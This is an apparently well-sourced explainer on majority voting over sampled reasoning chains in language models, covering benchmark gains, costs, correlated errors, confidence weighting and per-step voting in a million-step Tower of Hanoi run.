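PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 chains per question. Wang and colleagues found improvements in all four model families they tested, though the weakest model, UL2, only went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains on commonsense questions were smaller. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or ten chains.

These gains are relative to greedy decoding, which often does better than a single sampled chain. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sampled chain and 24.9% with a vote of five. The vote beat one sampled chain by 5.2 points but greedy decoding by only 1.3, because random sampling had lowered accuracy. Many recent studies compare the vote with the average sampled chain instead, which can make the gain look larger.

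One experiment tested whether voting protects against bad worked examples in the prompt. The researchers replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning with random ones but left the final answers alone, producing lines such as "7 + 6 = 5 cars". With greedy decoding, LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell from 17.1% with correct examples to 14.9% with faulty ones. Voting over 40 chains raised the score with faulty examples to 23.4%. But voting with correct examples reached 27.7%, so the faulty examples lowered the score by 4.3 points with voting and 2.2 points without it.

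Wang and colleagues also found that the winning answer was more likely to be correct when it had a larger share of the votes. They suggested using low agreement as a warning that the model's confidence is low. Later evidence supports this on average. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, agreement scored 0.92 for Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled and 0.95 without it.

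### How much voting still adds

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) argues that stronger models have made the method wasteful. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of its MATH-500 problems with one chain, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, using 20 chains improved the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 0.4 points. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly when it used more than 15 chains, and Loo concludes that extra chains add noise.

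That decline probably has another cause. Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions. Althoubi's experiments did count votes, and when the model usually got a problem right, a vote of eight answers got it wrong at most 0.2% of the time.

The gains are small mostly because the tests are easy. Althoubi found that eight votes added 1.1 points on MATH-500 for reasoning models and 3.5 for other models. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the reasoning models had made far fewer. The table shows the share of errors that voting removed on the harder tests in Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Deep Think with Confidence*, with PaLM for comparison. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

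| Model | Test | Votes | One chain | Vote | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 512 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 512 | 68.9% | 72.2% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 512 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 512 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 63% |

So voting can still help reasoning models a great deal when the questions are hard enough. But the competition tests have only 30 questions each, so GPT-OSS-120B's 14-point gain on HMMT amounts to about four questions.

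Much smaller votes can help too. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting over four chains raised the average score of three reasoning models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond from 64.5% to 71.8%, though one of them, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, did not improve on GPQA-Diamond. But *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) found that voting over three samples lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA and 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and reports that reliable gains often take 10 to 40 samples.

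Returns usually diminish well before 512 votes. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three reasoning models on 150 recent competition questions. Going from 8 votes to 16, one model's score fell from 71.3% to 69.6%, while the other two rose from 78.0% to 81.3% and from 84.0% to 84.2%.

### What the votes cost

Token use rises in proportion to the number of chains. According to Fu and colleagues, raising Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. Since 14 points on a 30-question test is about four questions, each additional correct answer required roughly 24 million tokens. With enough hardware, the chains can run in parallel, so the user need not wait much longer. But on a single A100 graphics processor, Parascandolo and colleagues needed an average of an hour to sample four Phi-4 chains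 for one AIME question.

With a fixed time limit, extra votes can lower accuracy. Nitarach entered a 2026 contest in which a program had five hours on one processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 31 correct answers with 8 votes per problem but scored 26 with 32 votes, because each chain had less time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B averaged 39.3 with 8 votes, so in Nitarach's own tests a better model helped more than extra votes. The winners of the two previous contests had used 48 and 64 votes and solved 29 and 34 problems, though the problems changed from year to year.

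Stopping early can save money. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) points out that a model that nearly always gives the same answer needs very few samples. Nitarach's program cancelled the remaining chains once four of the eight agreed.

Another approach is to get more information from each chain. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain three quarters of the way through, have the model write a new ending, and give more weight to answers that reappear. In the median case, this matched plain voting's plateau accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens. Weights that take less computation are less promising. Althoubi tried weighting votes by signals such as the model's confidence and the length of the chain. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a plain count.

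### Many ways to go wrong

The best argument for self-consistency is that different sound methods all lead to the same right answer, while mistakes at different steps usually lead to different wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a 60-mile bicycle trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and ask how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. These two chains share hardly any intermediate steps, so their agreement is better evidence than two copies of the same calculation would be.

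Iwase and colleagues' new endings provide some support for this. On problems from HMMT 2026, GPT-OSS-20B repeated its first answer 78% of the time if that answer was right, but only 30% if it was wrong, even though the new ending followed three quarters of the same chain. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four tests. These averages cover only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so they leave out those it always gets wrong, where a repeated mistake would do the most harm.

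If voting helps because errors scatter across different answers, it should help less on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options. In Fu and colleagues' results, this holds for Qwen3-32B but not for DeepSeek-8B, for which voting removed about the same share of errors on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond (26%) as on HMMT (27%). The benefit of voting must therefore depend on more than the number of possible answers.

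Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips in reasoning, which vary between samples, from gaps in knowledge, which tend to produce the same mistake every time. A model that has learned that a dozen is 10 will answer £19 however many times it is sampled. They admit they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

They also argue that the success of voting is evidence against LeCun's formula, because if errors compounded uniformly, more samples would only yield more failures. But voting still works in the 91-step example, where errors compound exactly as LeCun assumes, because the failures differ. The gains from voting are evidence that errors vary between samples, which is compatible with compounding.

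### What a vote needs

Self-consistency requires an answer that a program can extract and compare. "£28" and "28 pounds" have to count as the same vote, so Ma and Zhang standardised the format of answers before counting them, and treated missing or cut-off answers as abstentions. Essays and computer programs are harder to compare, since two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to judge whether two outputs agree. (Other methods vote on each step of a chain, which calls for comparable steps as well.)

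For voting to help, the correct answer must also be the one the model is most likely to give. If a model gives the correct answer, £28, in 30% of its chains and £31 in 50%, a vote over many chains is almost always wrong, so it does worse than a single chain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for cases like this, where voting lowers accuracy. Voting can backfire on many of the questions in a test and still raise the model's average score if it gains more on the others. How often voting backfires depends on how often separate chains make the same mistake.

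Some failures can't be fixed by counting the votes differently, because none of the sampled chains reaches the correct answer. Across Ma and Zhang's three models, a vote over 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared in none of the 16 chains.

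## Whether separate samples make the same mistake

Suppose the question asks how much the baker "made" instead of asking for her profit. Some chains will calculate her profit and answer £28. Others will calculate her takings and answer £48, without any arithmetic errors. The table shows the results of voting if each chain has a 40% chance of answering £28, a 45% chance of answering £48, and a 5% chance of giving each of three other answers.

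| Chains | Vote returns £28 | Vote returns £48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 15 | 42% | 58% |
| 101 | 29% | 71% |
| 1,001 | 4% | 96% |

Sampling a few chains helps slightly because the vote eliminates rare answers. Sampling more only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. In this example, the count at least shows that the vote was close. If 95% of the chains answered £48, the count would look the same as for an easy question that the model gets right.

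*Odds Law* (2026) shows that when a majority vote decides between two answers, the share of wrong majorities approaches the share of questions on which a single vote is right less than half the time. If that describes 12% of a model's questions, adding votes moves its error rate toward 12%, not zero. *Odds Law* also estimates the effect of correlation between votes. If the correlation is γ, n votes give a vote share about as steady as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes would. With γ at 0.2, 50 votes are equivalent to fewer than 5 independent ones, and adding more votes never raises that number above 5.

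### Where shared mistakes come from

Chains sampled for the same question don't influence each other, but they share the question, the prompt and the model's weights. Any of these can push them toward the same wrong answer. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may have a false belief, such as that a dozen is 10. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also names memorised shortcuts and a preference for options in certain positions as possible causes.

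To test the effect of position, Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and the majority favoured the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. The larger GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. The drop in accuracy is uncertain with so few questions, but some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests evidently comes from an option's position in the list.

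The answer key may sometimes be at fault. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models were all marked wrong on 6 of the 46 questions they had in common. On one, all four chose D where the key has B. The models may share a misconception, but Ding also found signs that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's preference for a wrong answer is enough to explain wrong majorities. The researchers put each question to five open-weight models in four runs of 32 votes. For every run with a wrong majority, they used the other runs to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities, kept the simulated runs that also had a wrong majority, and compared their levels of agreement with those of the real runs.

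The simulated votes agreed at least as much as the real ones for all five models, on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME, as one would expect when software samples each chain separately. If the model favours a wrong answer to a question, the majority can therefore be wrong even with no link between the chains.

For the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The data came from Ding's study, in which 53 participants in a graduate course ran the models with their own prompts, so the models' preferences probably shifted from one prompt to another. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than was observed. Their method can't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

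### Wrong on every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, which they call a self-consistent error. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. The questions tested knowledge of trivia and science, so the results apply more to factual errors than to slips in long calculations.

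Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a large model's mistakes, and voting can't remove them.

Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.88 at separating Llama-3.1-8B's varying errors from its correct answers on the science questions. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This follows almost directly from the definition, since these answers don't vary. But methods that don't compare samples also did worse. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on self-consistent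 ones. Adding a second classifier, which used a different model's activations as it processed the same answer, raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

### Most questions lose and the average gains

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at least 64 times. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

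Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average if the gains are larger than the losses, as they were in Bahuguna's data. For example, on six out of ten questions, a model might be right 20% of the time and usually give the same wrong answer, so voting over many samples reduces its accuracy to almost zero. If it is right 60% of the time on the other four, voting raises that to almost 100%, and average accuracy rises from 36% to 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points, respectively.

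The high backfire rates mostly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. Voting over many samples cuts a small chance of being right to almost zero, so nearly every question that a model usually gets wrong counts as a backfire, even if its chance only falls from 2% to zero. The votes were wrong on about 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so the backfire rates are not far below the highest possible. Llama was barely more accurate than random guessing, which would get 25%. When voting backfires, a single chain would usually have been wrong too.

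### The same weights with thinking on and off

Reasoning models differ from other models in their training as well as in how much they write, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3, which uses the same weights with thinking on or off. Versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters answered 1,171 questions from five tests, eight times in each mode.

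To measure how often wrong answers coincide, Althoubi used a collision index, calculated for each question with at least two wrong answers:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number of those that are a. The index is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. Suppose four chains get the baker's profit wrong, with three answering £31 and one £48. The index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. It would be 1 if all four had answered £31, and 0 if every answer had been different.

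Althoubi also counted the questions on which fewer than half of a model's answers were right. Voting often fails on these questions, which Althoubi calls the danger zone. The table shows both measures. AMC is another mathematics competition for school students.

| Test | Model | Collision index, thinking off | Collision index, thinking on | Danger zone, thinking off | Danger zone, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
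| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
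| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

With thinking on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons. The danger zone also shrank in all ten, from an average of 36.9% of questions to 13.6%.

The index might have risen only because the two modes fail on different questions. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 questions with thinking off and to only 25 with it on, and those 25 were probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Several of these increases could individually be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all nine were in the same direction.

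The index could rise because thinking removes scattered mistakes, rather than because it creates shared ones. Suppose that, of eight chains without thinking, two give the correct answer of £28, three answer £48, and three make different arithmetic slips. The index is 0.2, and £48 wins the vote. If thinking corrects the three slips, £28 wins by five votes to three, but the index rises to 1 because the remaining errors are all £48. This would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models lose their varying errors and keep the self-consistent ones.

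The two changes affect voting in opposite ways. When a model usually gets a question wrong, the right answer can still win the vote, but this is less likely if the wrong answers match than if they are scattered. On questions where only one to three of the eight answers were right, the smaller model's vote was correct 6.7% of the time with thinking on and 13.0% with it off. For the larger model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Althoubi treats this as weak evidence because there are few such questions when thinking is on.

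But thinking also gets the model to the point where it usually answers many more questions correctly, and on those questions the vote is almost always right, however the few errors are distributed. The two effects nearly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting removed 31% of the smaller model's errors with thinking on and 32% with it off. For the larger model, it removed 29% and 30%.

The results were different on the other four tests. Across the eight models Althoubi studied, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors on these tests and 9% of the other models' errors.

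### Confidence as a weight

If the most common answer is wrong, giving more weight to confident chains might select a better one. Althoubi's weighted votes never clearly beat a plain count, though, largely because the two methods gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

Part of the difficulty is that a model is confident in whatever answer its chain reaches. Bahuguna measured the probabilities at the point where Qwen2.5-7B writes the letter of its chosen option. Even in chains that disagreed with the majority, the odds of that letter over the next most likely option were typically hundreds of millions to one. Across the whole test, right answers were somewhat more likely than wrong ones to have a wide margin. But a weighted vote compares chains for the same question, and among those the margin did not distinguish right answers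 from wrong ones.

High confidence can accompany wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, Althoubi found that higher answer probability was associated with correct answers when thinking was off and with wrong ones when it was on. Iwase and colleagues compared five confidence measures on chains for the same question. For Ministral3-14B, four of the five tended to rate wrong chains above right ones on all four tests. The fifth, the model's self-reported score from 0 to 100, was close to chance. The measures worked better for some other models. One based on the end of the chain scored 0.73 (chance is 0.5) for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2026. A weighting scheme therefore needs testing on the particular model and kind of question before it is used.

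### Agreement as a gate

Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to take a larger vote. The program sampled eight answers and accepted the most common one if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 answers. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 percentage points lower than when the program always used 64 answers.

This gate could hardly have prevented a backfire, because it returns the most common answer whether it stops at eight samples or continues to 64. It did reduce computation, using 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Ding likewise calculated that stopping once the answers agree would use 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

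Sampling again after the vote rarely changes the answer either. After a vote over 16 chains, Ma and Zhang sampled eight more from the same model and replaced the original answer only if enough of the new chains agreed on a different one. The new chains corrected few errors and introduced few when five or six had to agree, and changed no answers when seven or eight had to.

### Votes from different models

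Different models sometimes make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA-Diamond question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on which of three Claude models was used, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance.

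The two results measure different things, since Tan and colleagues' figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, while Ding's covers only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore expose many of the first one's errors, but the two can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared mistakes probably explain only part of this gap, because weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. Ma and Zhang found no clear advantage in combining two models over using the more accurate one alone.

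### Rewriting the end of a chain

Iwase and colleagues' method, prefix consistency, rewrites the last quarter of each chain and gives extra weight to answers that reappear. It separated right chains from wrong ones better than any of the confidence measures in 15 of 20 combinations of model and test. Its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

Iwase and colleagues prove when the method works for a question with two possible answers. Let r_C be the chance that a right answer reappears and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. With enough chains, the weighted vote returns the right answer if a single chain is right more often than

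r_W / (r_C + r_W)

At GPT-OSS-20B's rates of 78% and 30% on HMMT 2026, a single chain has to be right only about 28% of the time, compared with more than 50% for a plain vote.

At the same rates, the baker's correct answer of £28 would win if only answers that reappeared counted. It would score 0.40 × 0.78 = 0.31, and £48 would score 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.14. But a chain that misreads the question at the start will probably still reach £48 after the model rewrites its last quarter. If £48 reappeared 90% of the time, it would score about 0.4 and win again. The method should therefore be better at catching slips near the end of a chain than an early misunderstanding, which remains when only the ending is rewritten.

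The method also has a weaker signal on hard questions, because right answers reappeared less often as questions became harder, while the rate for wrong answers changed little. The smallest gap was for Nemotron2-9B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, where right answers reappeared 45% of the time and wrong ones 37.5%. When the model was already accurate, as with Nemotron3-30B, which answered 90% of AIME 2025 questions correctly with one chain, the method used more tokens than plain voting to reach the same accuracy.

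### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among samples is good evidence that an answer is right when the model usually gets similar questions right and its mistakes usually vary. These conditions often don't hold on GPQA-Diamond, where the wrong options are plausible. The table shows how often the majority answer was right on that test, both overall and when agreement was high. High agreement means that at least 80% of samples gave the same answer in Ding's data, and at least 75% in Bahuguna's.

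| Model | Source | Right overall | Right when agreement was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ding | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Ding | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted for a chain of thought | Ding | 58% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ding | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ding | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bahuguna | 37% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | Bahuguna | 31% | 29% |

High agreement among GPT-4.1's samples was almost no help in identifying correct answers, because the model reached it on 77% of the questions, including many that it got wrong. Those prompts did not ask for a chain of thought. Asking GPT-4.1-mini for one made its high agreement more reliable. The Claude figures come from only 48 questions with ten samples each, so the difference between Sonnet and Opus may not be stable.

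High agreement between samples is also weaker evidence of a correct answer on a hard test than on an easy one. Suppose that a model reaches high agreement on 90% of the questions where its majority answer is right and on 60% of those where it is wrong. An answer with high agreement is then right 97% of the time if the majority is right on 95% of questions, but only 60% of the time if the majority is right on half of them.

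Agreement tends to be more informative when a question has many possible answers. In Ding's data, its correlation with a correct majority was between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options. Lucky guesses are part of the problem with multiple choice. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly in Althoubi's experiment. If it solved some questions and guessed at random among the four options on the rest, it solved (0.386 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 18%, of all the questions, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output could distinguish those from its unlucky guesses.

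A model can repeat a mistake even when the question is reworded, although rewording should remove mistakes caused by one ambiguous phrase. Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who put financial questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several wordings. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors came with at least 80% agreement across the wordings. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

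## Voting on every step instead of the final answer

When a program compares only final answers, each chain has already carried its mistakes through to the end. The program can instead hold a vote on each step before the model writes the next one. For the baker's problem, it would ask the model for 72 − 8 several times, take the most common answer, 64, and only then ask for 64 ÷ 4. If one reply is 68, the program discards it, and no later step relies on it.

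Suppose the model gets each of the baker's five steps right 90% of the time and makes the same mistake each time it gets a given step wrong. A single chain then has no errors 59% of the time. If the program samples each step until one result is two votes ahead, each step is right 98.8% of the time, and all five are right 94% of the time.

### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built MAKER, a system that votes on every step, and tested it on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, the best reasoning models solved the puzzle reliably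 only up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

MAKER treats every move as a separate task:

1. A program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier reasoning.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
3. The program discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.
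4. Each remaining reply counts as a vote for its move and position. The program keeps sampling until one candidate has k more votes than any other.
5. The winning move and position go into the prompt for the next call.

Voting on every step keeps outvoted mistakes out of the model's context, so they can't cause self-conditioning. But a mistake that wins the vote does more harm than it would in an ordinary chain, because the next call receives the wrong position with nothing to compare it against.

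### How large a lead a million steps needs

Let p be the per-step accuracy, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies to a step agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. Its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, it also gives the odds that the vote goes wrong. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and the chance that it wins at all s steps is

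P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At 99% accuracy, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. If voting on each step continues until one answer leads by 3 votes, the chance of a wrong result at any one step is about 1 in 99³, or 1 in 970,000. Over 1,048,575 moves, that gives 1.08 expected errors and a 34% chance of finishing without one. A lead of 4 reduces the expected errors to 0.011 and raises the chance of finishing without an error to 99%.

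| Required lead | 90% per-step accuracy | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0% | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | about 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Without voting, a model with 99% accuracy on each step would complete the puzzle about once in 10^4,577 attempts, so voting on final answers would be useless here.

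The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong result 99 times less likely. A lead of 5 would therefore give the same 99% chance of success on a task 99 times as long, with about 104 million steps.

The number of calls grows as n log n for n steps, only a little faster than the number of steps. With accuracy p, each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) votes per step. With 99% accuracy and a lead of 4, that is 4.1 votes per step, or 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that some tasks require this growth rate if a method can only sample at its current step and never learns whether it was right. A perfect checker at every step would remove the log n factor.

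Voting on longer blocks of moves would take far more computation, because two replies support each other only if they match on every move in the block. Long replies rarely do, so most of the computation is wasted. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the computation needed to reach a given lead in votes is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the accuracy per move and m is the number of moves in a block. At 99% accuracy, blocks of 100 moves take 2.7 times as much computation as single moves, and blocks of 1,000 take about 23,000 times as much.

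### The run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length first, would cost the least among the commercial models for a 95% chance of success. Its error rate was around 1 in 1,000, so they required a lead of 3 votes. The rate also stayed steady as they added disks, which matters because the formula uses a single p for every step.

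In the full run, voting selected the right move at all 1,048,575 steps. The run took more than three million calls, nearly all of them in the first three rounds of voting.

The errors were not fully independent, though. If they had been, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have made the first two votes both wrong on about one step in the entire run. When the researchers allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens and repaired faulty formatting, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Rejecting suspect replies reduced the number.

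The limit was 750 tokens because replies longer than about 700 were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one such reply, the model treated a disk as movable although another lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The format check also caught some wrong answers, because the program accepted a position only if it contained each of the 20 disks exactly once.

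Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These replies agreed on the move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways. Votes had to match in both move and position, so the program counted these replies as separate candidates, which split the votes for the wrong move.

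The run would probably have failed if such errors had been only slightly more common. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model to calculate the effect of shared errors. In a fraction ρ of steps, all the samples are copies of one another, and in the rest they are independent. If a single sample is wrong with probability ε, voting cannot reduce the error rate per step below ρε, however many samples are taken. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and ρ at 1%, the vote goes wrong on average at least once every 100,000 steps, and a run of a million steps succeeds about 0.003% of the time, however large the lead. The successful run suggests that shared errors were much rarer than this in the Tower of Hanoi, at least after the program had rejected the suspect replies.

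### What the model did not have to work out

The prompt gave the model a complete strategy in two rules. If the previous move was not of disk 1, the smallest, the model was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve disk 1. The researchers also decided in advance that each step would be one move, that each call needed only the previous move and current position, and that replies would have an exact format.

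The run therefore tests the ability to carry out a plan, not the ability to make one. Meyerson and colleagues designed it this way to separate the two abilities. They also acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. The strategy is the one that language models most often suggest when the prompt doesn't include one.

In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini divided up the work itself. Some calls proposed ways of splitting a multiplication into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. The results are encouraging, but multiplication also has exact answers and a well-known method.

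The Tower of Hanoi also suits step-by-step voting because a few short lists describe its position completely, so a model call doesn't need to see the earlier moves. Anchan and Sen point out that a million-step run can tolerate losing information at only about one handoff in a million, no matter how good the voting is.

One experiment measured the effect of handoffs between conversations on a task where passing on everything is harder. The model gpt-oss-20b had to keep the running balance of a ledger in which some entries reversed a transaction from 3 to 12 entries earlier and identified it only by its number. The experiment compared two versions of the system, both without voting. One worked through the whole ledger in a single conversation, while the other started a new conversation every five transactions, with a note from the previous conversation.

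| Transactions | Final balance right, one conversation | Final balance right, fresh start every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Starting afresh helped because the model made many more mistakes as the conversation grew. It got 2.7% of transactions wrong when the context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. But 10% is still a poor result. Anchan and Sen estimate that each handoff reduced the chance of success by about 3.5%, although the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no loss. At that rate, the 19 handoffs in a ledger of 100 transactions would by themselves roughly halve the chance of success.

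### A few hard steps

In *LEAD*, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé tested voting on single steps in a less forgiving puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right, and one empty cell between them, and the two colours have to swap places. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so a puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour takes 195, compared with the million in MAKER's run. As with MAKER, the prompt contained the best strategy, and the model made one move per call.

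In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on each move. In Checkers Jumping, it got nearly every move right, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong more than half the time when there were 15 checkers of each colour.

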